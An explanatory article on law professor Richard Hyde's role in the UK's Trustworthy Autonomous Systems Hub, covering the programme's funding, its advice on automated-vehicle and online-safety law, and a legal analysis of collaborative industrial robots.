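# Richard Hyde's work in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

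## The Hub and Hyde's place in it

Richard Hyde is Professor of Law, Regulation and Governance at the University of Nottingham. He was a co-investigator in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, which coordinated a £33 million British research programme that began in 2020. A co-investigator is named in a grant as sharing responsibility for the research under its lead. An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes some decisions without a person directing each one, such as a driverless car or a cleaning robot. Hyde worked with computer scientists, engineers and social scientists to advise law reformers and Parliament, analyse the law on robots that work beside people, and study how people respond to particular machines. Nearly all of this was joint work, and other people led much of it.

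### How the programme worked

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, paid for the programme from its Strategic Priorities Fund, and its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council managed it. The Hub received £12 million, according to the University of Nottingham's June 2020 press release, *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. The University of Southampton led the Hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. Sarvapali Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, was its director. Derek McAuley, a professor of digital economy at Nottingham, was deputy director and headed the Nottingham team. The grant ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, according to King's College London's project record, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*.

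Besides the Hub, the programme had six nodes, separate research groups that each had their own theme. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists the funded groups: functionality at Bristol, governance and regulation at Edinburgh, resilience at York, trust at Heriot-Watt, verifiability at Leicester and security at Lancaster. Some accounts give seven nodes, which was the number planned in mid-2020, before UKRI had awarded any.

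For a further theme, responsibility, UKRI (2021) instead invited bids for up to four grants, worth £3 million in all, on how to trace responsibility for an autonomous system's decisions and failures. The Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project* reported that three projects won funding. These grants may have replaced the seventh node. Middleton (2021), in slides for a defence audience, put the Hub at £11.7 million and each node at £3 million, or £29.7 million for a Hub and six nodes. Adding the responsibility grants brings the sum to £32.7 million, close to the programme's total. The link is only an inference from these sums, as UKRI did not present the grants as a replacement.

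Hyde's legal research belonged to the Hub itself, although regulation was the theme of the Edinburgh node and the responsibility grants went to separate teams. Part of the Hub's job was to fill gaps between the nodes. Riley interviewed Ramchurn about that job for the Hub's podcast in November 2020 (*What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*). Ramchurn described a research programme that could start new projects as needs arose, an advocacy and engagement programme that carried results to the public and government, and a skills programme to train people who could work across disciplines.

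The research money moved in small amounts. Middleton set out four channels, which differed mainly in who could take part:

- "Agile" projects were for the three Hub universities and their partners.
- "Integrator" projects were open to the whole TAS network, nodes included.
- "Pump-priming" grants were open to any UK research organisation. The Hub had up to £5 million for these, in awards of £50,000 to £150,000, and expected to fund between 25 and 80 projects over four years.
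- "Grand challenges" gathered ideas from anywhere in the world, which the Hub could then develop through the other channels.

In August 2021, Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme* (2021) offered a round of eight to ten twelve-month grants for teams that mixed disciplines, particularly the social sciences, arts and humanities. Such a scheme favours short studies by mixed teams over long legal treatises, and most of Hyde's publications from these years are studies of this kind. The Hub also regularly responded to government consultations, which is the context for Hyde's policy submissions.

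The programme held a closing showcase in London in March 2024. Its successor, Responsible AI UK, had begun on 1 May 2023 with Ramchurn as chief executive. Responsible AI UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), puts its funding at £35 million, while the University of Southampton's launch announcement, *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), gave £31 million. McAuley joined the new leadership team, as did Joel Fischer, the Hub's research director and a frequent co-author of Hyde's. Hyde is not on the team list in the annual report.

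### Trustworthy in principle, trusted in practice

The Hub's stated aim was autonomous systems that are "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". A trustworthy system does what its makers claim, safely and reliably, and engineers can gather evidence of this through testing, assurance and certification. Even so, people may not trust the system enough to rely on it where they encounter it. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* covered both objective assurance and the more subjective judgement of users, industry and the public.

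A system can work properly and still not be trusted. In the interview with Riley, Ramchurn gave the example of the Nest thermostat, which learns a household's habits and sets the temperature automatically. Members of a family often want different temperatures, and in one study people who disliked the automatic choices switched the feature off. People can also trust a system more than its abilities justify. Ramchurn said that users tend to think these systems are more intelligent than they are. They may assume, for instance, that a system already knows their preferences, then lose confidence in it when it doesn't.

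He contrasted both cases with a washing machine, which follows fixed rules in a closed drum, so people start it and go out to work. A program asked to choose and book a holiday has to infer unstated preferences, and its owner cannot easily see the basis for its choice. Testing the software more thoroughly would solve only part of that problem, because what people need from it depends on who they are and where they use it. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws lessons from the TAS programme, distinguishes between the two ideas for much the same reason, since people may trust a system in one domain and not in another, depending on how well they understand its limits.

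In a chart that runs from "trustworthy by design" to "trusted in practice", Middleton placed verification and safety assurance at the design end, and regulation, certification and accountability at the far end, under societal acceptance. That seems only half right, because law can also affect design. A liability rule can reassure a pedestrian that somebody will pay if a driverless car hits them, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to build a safer car before anyone has formed an opinion of it. The distinction between trustworthiness and trust also limits what any one kind of research can show. A survey in which cleaners say they like a robot is evidence of trust, but little evidence that the robot is safe. Similarly, showing that a legal rule is sound does not show that it will increase public confidence, since people may not know about it.

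### Hyde's background and post

Hyde came to autonomous systems from food and consumer law. Hyde's University of Nottingham staff profile says Hyde was previously a regulatory solicitor at the law firm Browne Jacobson, advising businesses on food safety and advertising before they launched products and representing them when regulators investigated. Hyde joined Nottingham in January 2013 and has been a professor since August 2019. Hyde's doctorate, on how the law protects consumers in outbreaks of food poisoning, became the book *Regulating Food-borne Illness* (2015). Hyde later studied environmental health officers at work and what regulators do with information from whistleblowers. Hyde is also an associate editor of *Charlesworth and Percy on Negligence*, a reference work for lawyers.

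Some of this earlier research combined law with the measurement of behaviour. The University of Nottingham's *Professor Richard Hyde's Outputs* lists a 2019 article with Kathy Conklin and Fabio Parente on whether reading scores can show that a consumer contract is in plain language, and a 2020 paper, led by Martin Flintham, about a virtual-reality game in which players have to keep food safe while cooking burgers for a queue of customers. Their methods are similar to those Hyde later used in the Hub, although neither is a study of autonomous systems.

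The clearest evidence that Hyde held a post in the Hub is a consultation response on driverless cars by Ramchurn, McAuley and colleagues. *Response to the Law Commissions’ Consultation Paper Automated Vehicle* lists Hyde as a co-investigator and as the corresponding author, the contact for questions about the document. The Law Commissions are the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. Hyde's listing as corresponding author suggests a central part in the response, though it does not show who drafted which answer. The Hub had many co-investigators, including Gary Burnett, a specialist in how drivers interact with vehicles, who was also at Nottingham, and ten people at King's College London.

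### Negligence, product liability and soft law

Negligence is legal liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. A familiar example is a driver who looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist. The cyclist has to show that the driver owed a duty of care, fell below the standard the law requires, and thereby caused the injury. The standard does not vary with the individual. In *Nettleship v Weston*, an English case about a driving lesson, the court held a learner to the same standard as a competent driver.

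Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim from the producer without proving that anyone was careless. If the handle of a new kettle breaks off and the boiling water scalds its owner, the owner need only prove that the kettle was defective, meaning less safe than people generally have a right to expect, and that the defect caused the burn. Causation is usually simple to prove with a kettle, but it becomes much harder when a person and a machine share a task. The injured party may be unable to prove whether the human, the software or some component was the cause, a problem lawyers call causal uncertainty.

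Soft law consists of codes, guidance and standards that steer conduct without being statute. Under the advertising industry's code, for example, the Advertising Standards Authority may require a company to take down a misleading poster, with no court involved. Soft law is attractive for a fast-moving technology because, as Hyde pointed out in a 2021 podcast interview, an expert body or an industry can revise a code far more quickly than Parliament can pass an Act. Soft law can also affect the other two, since a judge deciding whether someone took reasonable care may look at what the relevant code advised.

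### Hyde's Hub outputs

Besides the driverless-car response, Hyde co-wrote the Hub's six-author evidence to a parliamentary committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, *Written evidence submitted by Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* (Ramchurn, Middleton and colleagues, 2021). Riley interviewed Hyde for the podcast episode *Legal and Ethical Problems with AI*, and Hyde later sat on the panel for another of Riley's episodes, *Would you Trust a Driverless Car?*. Among the research papers, *Not the Law's First Rodeo*, by Leesakul, Clos and Hyde, gives a legal analysis of "cobots", industrial robots that work alongside people. The table lists authors in their published order, so the first name is normally the lead author. Ramchurn may be listed first on the two submissions partly because of the directorship.

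| Date | Output | Lead and co-authors | Kind | Tie to the Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Response to the Law Commissions on automated vehicles | Ramchurn; McAuley, Burnett, Hyde, Chen, Hawkey | Consultation response | All six authors were in the Hub |
| February 2021 (recording) | *Legal and Ethical Problems with AI* | Riley, interviewing Hyde | Podcast | The Hub's own podcast |
| September 2021 | Evidence on the draft Online Safety Bill | Ramchurn; Middleton, McAuley, Webb, Hyde, Lisinska | Evidence to Parliament | Submission in the Hub's name |
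| August 2023 | Trust in a disinfection robot | Trigo; Reyes-Cruz, Maior, Pepper, Price, Leonard, Tochia, Hyde, Watson, Fischer | User study | Shared authors, including the Hub's research director |
| September 2024 | Tool to help small organisations automate decisions | Baguley; Fischer, Hyde | Prototype with a brief evaluation | Paper at the TAS '24 symposium |
| September 2024 | *Not the Law's First Rodeo* | Leesakul; Clos, Hyde | Legal analysis | Paper at the TAS '24 symposium |
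| 2025 | Liability communication, in *Transport Reviews* | Akarsu; Shukla, Winter, Onitiu, Naiseh, Nichele, Lisinska, Hyde | Literature review | On Southampton's list of Hub outputs |

These ties vary in strength. The Hub itself produced the submissions and the podcast, and the University of Southampton counts the *Transport Reviews* article among the Hub's research outputs. TAS '24, the Second International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, took place in Austin, Texas, the month after the Hub's grant ended. A paper there belongs to the programme's field, but its inclusion does not show who funded the research. Shared authors are even weaker evidence, because academics usually work on several grants at once.

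It is unclear whether two other papers by Hyde and colleagues were Hub work. One, from 2025, reports what museum professionals think of telepresence robots, which let people look around a gallery remotely. Fischer is one of its eleven authors, and the TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) included a "Telepresence Robot Playground" on the use of such robots in the cultural sector. A connection is therefore likely, though the exhibit does not prove that the Hub funded the paper. The evidence for "Workplace 4.0" (2022), about digital technology and the manufacturing workforce, is weaker. Natalie Leesakul and Hyde worked on both this paper and the later cobot paper, but that overlap is not enough to make it Hub work.

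## Advice to lawmakers and the public on driverless cars and online safety

### The podcast interview

The fullest account of Hyde's own views is the interview that Riley recorded for the Hub's podcast on 18 February 2021. Hyde said regulation should stop autonomous systems from injuring people, misleading them or costing them money. It should also keep the technology from getting such a bad reputation that nobody adopts it. This is difficult because lawmakers may be writing rules for machines that do not exist yet.

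Lawmakers mostly wait to regulate new technology, because it is easier to write a law for a problem that somebody has already identified. By then, though, companies and users have formed habits, as happened with social media. Hyde's historical examples of this delay are uneven. Radio fits well enough, since Marconi applied for his British patent in 1896 and Parliament did not require licences for wireless until 1904. But Hyde also said, wrongly, that cars had no speed limit until the 1930s. The Locomotive Act 1865 held steam-driven road vehicles to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and the Motor Car Act 1903 set a 20 mph limit for cars. Parliament abolished that limit in 1930, then introduced the 30 mph limit for built-up areas a few years later. Strict limits on road vehicles therefore came before the car, which is nearly the opposite of Hyde's point.

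Hyde also misdated the review of driverless-car law. In Hyde's account, the government passed an Act and about two years later asked the Law Commission whether it had got the law right. The Act was the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the Society for Computers and Law dates the start of the review to the same year in *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* (2022). The Act dealt mainly with insurance and electric charging, while the government asked the Commissions how to introduce automated vehicles safely. The review looks more like a planned next step than a repair, though covering the subject still took far more than one statute.

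Hyde suggested responding to slow legislation with soft law, which is quicker to change. The drawback is that the people who write an industry code know the technology well and often want it to succeed, so others need to take part and ask whether this is the right way to develop it. Hyde gave the example of websites that push people into bad decisions, where a designer can follow a list of design rules more easily than interpret a statute. Riley doubted that an industry code could work for machines that can kill, such as drones and driverless cars, but moved the conversation on to food before Hyde could reply. The objection is serious because the pedestrian whom a code is meant to protect has no say in whether a company signs it.

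Driving rules are also hard to program because they rely on judgement. Drivers must take reasonable care, and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads, often leaves them to decide what the situation requires. A driver should keep off the pavement, for instance, but may edge onto it to let an ambulance through. People manage this fairly well, but an engineer would have to specify the exception, or find enough training data for the car to learn it, without also teaching the car to mount pavements at other times. Hyde compared law to software that people have patched for centuries. Much of the law lies in court decisions and earlier statutes, so it is hard to reduce to a single command. He therefore saw a role for people who know some law and some engineering and can translate legal concepts into guidelines that designers can use.

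The most concrete examples in the interview are about food, though Hyde was speculating. An inspector who visits a factory may see only a signed sheet recording that somebody cleaned it at two o'clock on Tuesday. A robot vacuum cleaner's log would show where and how often it had run, but not whether the floor was clean. Cameras could pick out workers without gloves, and cheap sensors could detect horse meat in a lasagne. A robot chef would be harder to inspect. If it learned from top pizza chefs who don't always wash their hands between ingredients, it might copy the shortcut, and an inspector would need new skills to find that in the data. Food businesses may not want so much information leaving the building, and constant monitoring affects workers' privacy. Hyde still favoured more openness, particularly for people who order takeaways from kitchens they cannot see.

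### The response to the Law Commissions

In 2021, Ramchurn and colleagues answered 58 numbered questions from the Law Commissions on how to regulate automated vehicles. Hyde was the corresponding author for this response from the Hub. Twenty-seven of the answers consist only of "Agreed" or "Yes", and another eight are "No response". The other 23 add a reason, a condition or a suggestion, usually in one to three sentences. The answers contain no new research findings. They give a position that all six authors accepted, and it is mostly impossible to tell who wrote what. One answer, on how openly companies should deal with consumers, cites Hyde's earlier article on reading scores. The longest, on product liability, matches the doctoral topic of another author, Didier Hawkey.

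The Commissions published their final report on 26 January 2022. McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, described its proposals as a shift from holding the human driver accountable towards new systems of safety assurance. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Several of the Hub's answers resemble the Act, but that is poor evidence of influence, because the Commissions had put forward many of the ideas themselves and the Hub could simply answer "Agreed". The Commissions also had plenty of other advice. The IAAF, a motor trade body, reported in *Law Commission publishes report on autonomous vehicles* that they received 404 written responses over three consultation papers and held more than 350 meetings.

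Most of the Act is not yet in force. Its central part, under which the Secretary of State will authorise vehicles to drive themselves, needs further regulations. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for them. A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses began on 15 May 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve started selling rides in London on 3 September, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explained that they used ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver ready to intervene. At that time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that nobody had launched a fully driverless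 passenger service in Europe.

### How well a driverless car should drive

The Commissions asked how safe an automated vehicle should be, and Ramchurn and colleagues chose the human standard from *Nettleship v Weston*. In that 1971 Court of Appeal case, a learner driver had failed to straighten the wheel after a left turn and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of the friend who was teaching her. She was doing her best, but the court made no allowance for her inexperience. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could not excuse a bad manoeuvre by saying that its software was new. The Hub's own reason was that if every car is held to the same standard, pedestrians need not adjust their expectations according to who or what is driving, which they often could not tell from the kerb.

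In the interview, Hyde asked, without answering, whether people should expect an autonomous vehicle to stop where it would be unreasonable to expect a human driver to. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows for this higher standard. It requires the Secretary of State to prepare safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

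The Hub's answer is close to the Act's, but the two apply at different stages. A court deciding a negligence claim judges one manoeuvre after the event, while the Act's principles help an official decide in advance whether a vehicle may drive itself at all. A car could have a better record than human drivers over millions of miles and still, on one occasion, hit somebody whom any careful driver would have avoided. The human standard may also not satisfy the public. The London Assembly Transport Committee said the public wanted more reassurance about driverless vehicles than about ordinary ones, and doubted that safety results from American cities would apply in London.

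Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey and then ask a person to take over. Ramchurn and colleagues wanted this request to reach people with hearing loss, and recommended giving important information in several forms, including vibration, because that helps every driver. The Act similarly requires that, so far as is reasonably practicable, the request can be perceived by anyone who might legally be in charge, with particular regard to people with disabilities. The car must also keep driving safely while the person gets ready, and be able to handle the situation if nobody responds.

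The Hub disagreed with the Commissions on only a few points, one of which was driving lessons. It wanted the instructor to be the person in charge while the car drives itself, and the learner to take on a driver's legal duties once the time for the handover has run out. That would put a learner in control just after the car has handed back the driving, perhaps because it could not continue. Under *Nettleship*, the learner would then have to meet the full standard expected of a competent driver. The UK government has also not finished its work on handovers. *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on draft safety principles on 17 June, but the draft leaves the safety of handovers to other parts of the rules.

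### Investigations, cyberattacks and data

Ramchurn and colleagues asked for routine investigation of near misses, so that a regulator would not have to wait for an injury. They also suggested linking fines to a company's turnover, as European data protection law does, presumably because a fixed sum that would ruin a small firm might mean little to a large carmaker. The Act goes part of the way on investigations. The Secretary of State will be able to demand information about why a vehicle broke a traffic rule, or whether it still drives safely enough, even if nobody was hurt, but this power is weaker than a duty to study every near miss. Regulators will also be able to fine companies, according to *Liability to Licensing* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

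In road transport, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on providers of essential services, applied only to road authorities. The Hub saw this as a gap in cybersecurity and wanted a review of whether the regulations should also apply to the main companies behind automated vehicles. It also pointed out that an attacker could block a remote operator's connection to a vehicle so that the operator cannot take over in time, and that it might then be unfair to make the operator or the operator's insurer pay for the crash. Who should be liable for cyber breaches more broadly is still undecided. Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult on the question in 2027.

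The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The Hub proposed extending the Bureau's schemes to victims of uninsured or untraced vehicles, or setting up an equivalent.

Its answer on data is more debatable. A car's records can reveal who was driving and what that person does each day, and one car may have several users but only one owner. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore wanted disclosure to insurers to depend on the users' consent, not the owner's. This protects privacy, but a driver who caused a crash would have a reason to refuse. The data-sharing section of the Act does not mention consent. It allows regulations to require companies to share information with insurers, but the regulations must state the purpose.

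The Hub also noticed a problem with keeping data for only three years. That is the usual time limit for personal injury claims, but for a child the three years start at age 18. If a car hits a seven-year-old in 2030, the company could delete the records in 2033, while the child could sue until 2044.

### A crash with shared control

The Hub's most developed answer is about product liability. Ramchurn and colleagues warned that when a driver and a car share the driving, claims by injured people and insurers could fail because of uncertainty about what caused the harm.

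Suppose a car is steering itself while its driver supervises with both hands on the wheel. It swerves and hits a cyclist. The car's log shows that the steering system was on and that somebody moved the wheel half a second before the swerve. The driver may have carelessly jerked the wheel, or the software may have misread a patch of new tarmac and begun to swerve, and the driver was trying to correct it. After hearing the experts, the court finds a 45% chance that the driver's carelessness caused the crash, a 45% chance that a software defect did, and a 10% chance that something else did, such as a pothole.

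To win a negligence claim against the driver, the cyclist has to show that the driver's carelessness more likely than not caused the crash. A claim against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 requires the same proof about a defect. Neither probability reaches 50%, so both claims fail, although there is a 90% chance that one or the other was the cause. The cyclist might still win by proving that the driver was supervising the car badly. The driver's insurer would then pay, but it would also lack proof that a defect caused the crash if it tried to recover the money from the manufacturer. A driver hurt in the same crash would be worse off, because they could sue only the manufacturer.

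The 2018 Act solves part of this. When an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The insurer, which has more money and expertise than a cyclist, then has to prove the cause. But according to Simmons & Simmons, the rule applies when the car is driving without any human assistance, so it would not cover the shared driving in this example. By February 2026 the government had not published the list of vehicles the rule applies to.

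Ramchurn and colleagues wanted a review of product liability law as a whole, not only for driverless cars. They pointed to the treatment of software and to the meaning of "defect", which they considered still unclear more than thirty years after the 1987 Act left judges to develop it. The Law Commission is now conducting a review of this breadth. Its *Product liability* consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, with a final report due in late 2027. Its provisional proposals would count software and AI systems as products and give courts a clearer framework for deciding what is defective. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, courts could presume a defect unless the producer disproved it, and there would be a mechanism for sharing the risk.

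These proposals cover most of what the Hub asked for, and came five years later, after many other people had made similar complaints. They may not help the cyclist, because even if the software were presumed defective, the cyclist would still have to prove that the defect, and not the driver, caused the swerve. Much could depend on how the risk-sharing mechanism works. The review covers England and Wales, while Northern Ireland is due to adopt the European Union's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026, according to *Product Liability reform*, a note from another law firm, CMS.

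### The draft Online Safety Bill

In September 2021 Hyde and five colleagues advised a parliamentary committee on a bill to make online platforms deal with harmful content. Their submission, *A Response to Draft Online Safety Bill* (Ramchurn, Middleton and colleagues, 2021), made four recommendations based on existing research. Hyde was fifth of the six authors, and much of the evidence concerns psychology, misinformation and machine learning, which were other authors' specialities.

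They wanted platforms to assess the risk from low-level harmful content that builds up over time. A single unkind message may be too mild to count as harmful, but a year of them can contribute to depression or self-harm. Parliament did not add the proposed wording to the Online Safety Act 2023, though the Act's description of bullying content includes content that forms part of a campaign of mistreatment. The Hub had wanted the same change for adults, but the government dropped the planned duties on legal content harmful to adults before the bill passed. Ofcom, the regulator, has since proposed making platforms more closely control children's access to content about depression or body stigma, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Body stigma and depression content earmarked for stricter UK regulation*.

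Ramchurn and colleagues supported the government's decision to leave misinformation out of the bill. They thought it was a serious problem, but that without a clear definition companies would have to decide for themselves what was misleading, which would put free expression at risk. The 2023 Act imposes no general duty to remove misinformation, but it created an advisory committee on the subject and an offence of knowingly sending false messages intended to cause harm.

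The Hub also recommended that platforms reassess the risk of illegal content before any significant change in the type or volume of material they handle, because an AI moderation model that works on familiar posts may make new mistakes on unfamiliar ones. The Act kept the more general requirement to reassess before a significant change in the service's design or operation. A platform that suddenly attracts a different kind of post, without changing anything itself, might not have to reassess.

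Finally, the Hub wanted Ofcom to be free to improve media literacy by means other than educational schemes, with different approaches for different groups. It also wanted Ofcom to judge the results by more than views and likes. The Act's final wording covers activities and initiatives in general, which is close to what the Hub asked for.

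## Whether robots that work beside people need new law

In *Not the Law's First Rodeo*, Leesakul and colleagues considered whether a gap in the law was holding back cobots, industrial robots designed to work alongside people. They concluded that existing British and European law can govern the cobots now in use, though later, more capable ones may need new law.

Leesakul (2024) had reached the same view in a doctoral thesis, *Robotics and the law*. Leesakul interviewed 15 experts and sorted the obstacles to adopting cobots into ten themes. Regulation was only one of them, and others included trust, insurance and design. The conference paper contains legal analysis but no interviews, so it can show whether rules apply to cobots, but not whether doubts about the law have stopped any factory from buying one.

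### What counts as a cobot

People usually call a robot a cobot if it can work without a cage around it. Leesakul and colleagues found this too loose, because a robot can share a room with people without collaborating with them. Their term, "collaborative industrial embodied autonomous systems", covers robots that assist, collaborate with or manage workers. They made it broad to include machines that do not exist yet. Their ten-row table of current examples consists mostly of robot arms and mobile robots, including a vacuum cleaner. Only one entry, a humanoid research project called SecondHands, counts as truly collaborative.

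Much of their argument that the law is adequate depends on today's cobots not yet being able to collaborate properly. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, similarly says that in most current uses, people and cobots do separate tasks side by side or take turns. But cobots are no longer rare. In a 2024 European survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported using them at work.

Leesakul and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that existing law is enough. When a robot learns, it is hard to trace a mistake to its developer, producer or operator. Under *Bolam*, a 1957 negligence case, courts judge skilled professionals against the opinion of others in their field, but several professions may have worked on one cobot. Cobots can cause mental strain as well as physical injury, for instance when one worker has to supervise several robots. A robot that monitors workers to avoid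 hitting them also collects data that a manager could use for surveillance.

### Guards and physical contact

Caging a cobot defeats its purpose, so the rules on guards are especially important. Leesakul and colleagues examined the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, and adapt their precautions to whether people merely share a space with the machine or interact with it. But if they rely on a protective device, such as a sensor that stops the machine, they will have to ensure that nobody can reach the moving parts. Leesakul and colleagues thought that wearable sensors might help, but that the rules still favoured keeping people and robots apart. They warned that this could deter manufacturers from making cobots.

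That warning is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because if the rules discourage companies from building robots that truly collaborate, the lack of such robots cannot show that the rules are adequate.

The rules probably accommodate cobots better than Leesakul and colleagues thought. The European Union requires manufacturers to design hazards out first, and to add guards or protective devices only where risks persist. An arm that is slow, light and padded enough may not need a guard. The 2006 directive has the same rule on protective devices, and companies have sold cobots under that directive for years. EU-OSHA describes a method called power and force limiting, which allows contact between the worker and the moving robot but stops the robot before the force or pressure exceeds a set limit. Leesakul and colleagues cited a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for such methods.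 Its requirements are now part of the main safety standard for industrial robots, EN ISO 10218, revised in 2025.

Some doubt remains, because a force sensor that stops the arm on contact looks like a protective device, and the worker can reach the arm while it moves. Official guidance may settle the point, but it is incomplete. The *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a summary kept up to date by the safety software company IBF Solutions, reported in November 2026 that the European Commission had released only four chapters of the official guidance. None is about contact between people and robots, and the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

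Leesakul and colleagues also expected cobots to count as high-risk under the proposed version of the EU's AI Act that they discussed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

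The EU's rules on high-risk AI may affect few cobots at first. The UK government believes that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk test (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*, 2026). To meet it, a machine must use AI that affects safety and belong to a category for which the EU requires outside assessment, though some manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following approved standards. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. Great Britain is keeping its 2008 machinery regulations for now, but it accepts machines that meet the EU's requirements and plans to bring its own into line with them.

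The EU wrote the Machinery Regulation partly because the Commission had reported in 2020 that older safety law had gaps on AI and robotics. Leesakul and colleagues reasonably treat the new rules as evidence that the law keeps up with technology, though this means existing law is adequate partly because legislators had just changed it.

### The law of the horse

The wider argument draws on a dispute about the early internet. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, compared cyberlaw to a "law of the horse". Courts hear cases about horse sales and people kicked by horses, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about contract or negligence in general. Easterbrook thought lawyers should understand the general rules and apply them to new technology.

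Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that lawyers could learn something from cyberspace, because law was only one of four things that regulated behaviour there. The others were markets, social norms and architecture, meaning the code that determines what users can do. The same four things regulate a cobot. For example, a speed limit in its control software restrains it more reliably than a sign on the factory wall. In 2015 Ryan Calo argued that robots would probably require broader changes in the law. Unlike websites, they can physically injure people. They can also behave in ways that nobody programmed, and people tend to react to them as if they were alive.

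Leesakul and colleagues mostly agreed with Easterbrook but did not rule out Calo's view. They wanted lawyers to test existing rules against the technology before writing new ones. That order is sensible, but it makes their conclusion depend on how well the existing rules deal with an actual injury.

### Who should pay for an injury

The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots in a 2017 resolution. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users might take out cover together or pay into a compensation fund, and have their liability limited in return. An injured worker could then receive money before anyone worked out which party was at fault.

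Kelley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the law treat robots somewhat like domestic animals. The owner would be liable for carelessness, such as poor maintenance, and the manufacturer for defects. Leesakul and colleagues thought this suited household robots better, but they also thought a factory that neglected its cobots would be in a similar position to a careless owner.

They rejected legal personhood, under which the robot itself would owe the damages. Gerhard Wagner has pointed out that the robot's manufacturer and users would have to provide the money to pay them. Insurance achieves the same thing without a new kind of legal person.

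Guerra, Parisi and Pi proposed "manufacturer residual liability" in 2022. Operators and victims would bear losses caused by their own negligence, while the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent. Leesakul and colleagues objected that people might blame the robot's unpredictability instead of anyone's carelessness, but the model is meant for that situation, since the manufacturer would then pay.

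They preferred insurance combined with keeping the robot's data. A new compulsory scheme for robots would need legislation, which is hard to reconcile with their advice against new laws. They did not discuss existing insurance, although the Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 already requires most British employers to insure against injuries to their staff.

### When the log shows the fault

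Their use of data relies on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the nature of an accident. In an English case from 1865, bags of sugar fell on a man outside a warehouse. The warehouse company controlled the bags, and bags do not usually fall on people unless somebody has been careless, so the accident itself was evidence of the company's negligence. Bryan Casey argued in 2019 that courts could apply the rule to robots, using the robots' recordings.

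Suppose a worker holds a metal panel while a cobot drives screws into it. The arm is supposed to stop if its camera detects a hand in the way, but one morning it breaks her finger. According to the log, the camera detected her hand and the safety software sent a stop command a tenth of a second later. The arm kept moving for another 0.6 seconds and hit her. The manufacturer had installed an update the night before, and nobody had changed the settings since.

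The log shows that the worker did nothing unusual, the camera worked, and something failed between the order to stop and the motors, which settles most of the argument about causation. This does not prove carelessness, but an arm normally stops when ordered to if the manufacturer has tested its update properly. A court could therefore infer negligence unless the manufacturer offered another explanation, such as a worn brake that the factory should have replaced.

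*Res ipsa loquitur* normally requires the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the harm, which is hard to show when a person and a robot share a task. The log helps by ruling out the worker as the cause. But the more fully a log explains an accident, the less she needs the rule, which is most useful when direct evidence is missing. Leesakul and colleagues do not clearly separate using data to support the rule from using it to explain the accident directly. An accurate log can also explain little. If this one had recorded only that the camera detected no hand, the cause might have been poor training data, bad lighting or a dirty lens.

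Their account also leaves out a simpler claim, under product liability law. They wrote that this law covers only domestic cobots, which is wrong for injuries. Section 5 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death and personal injury wherever the product was in use, so the worker could claim for her finger without proving carelessness. Only the rules on damaged property are limited to things for private use, which means the factory could not claim under the Act for a smashed conveyor belt.

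However, the 1987 Act gives the producer a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the cobot, and the update may have introduced this defect. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and keeps manufacturers liable for updates under their control. It does not apply in Great Britain, where the Law Commission's review is still under way.

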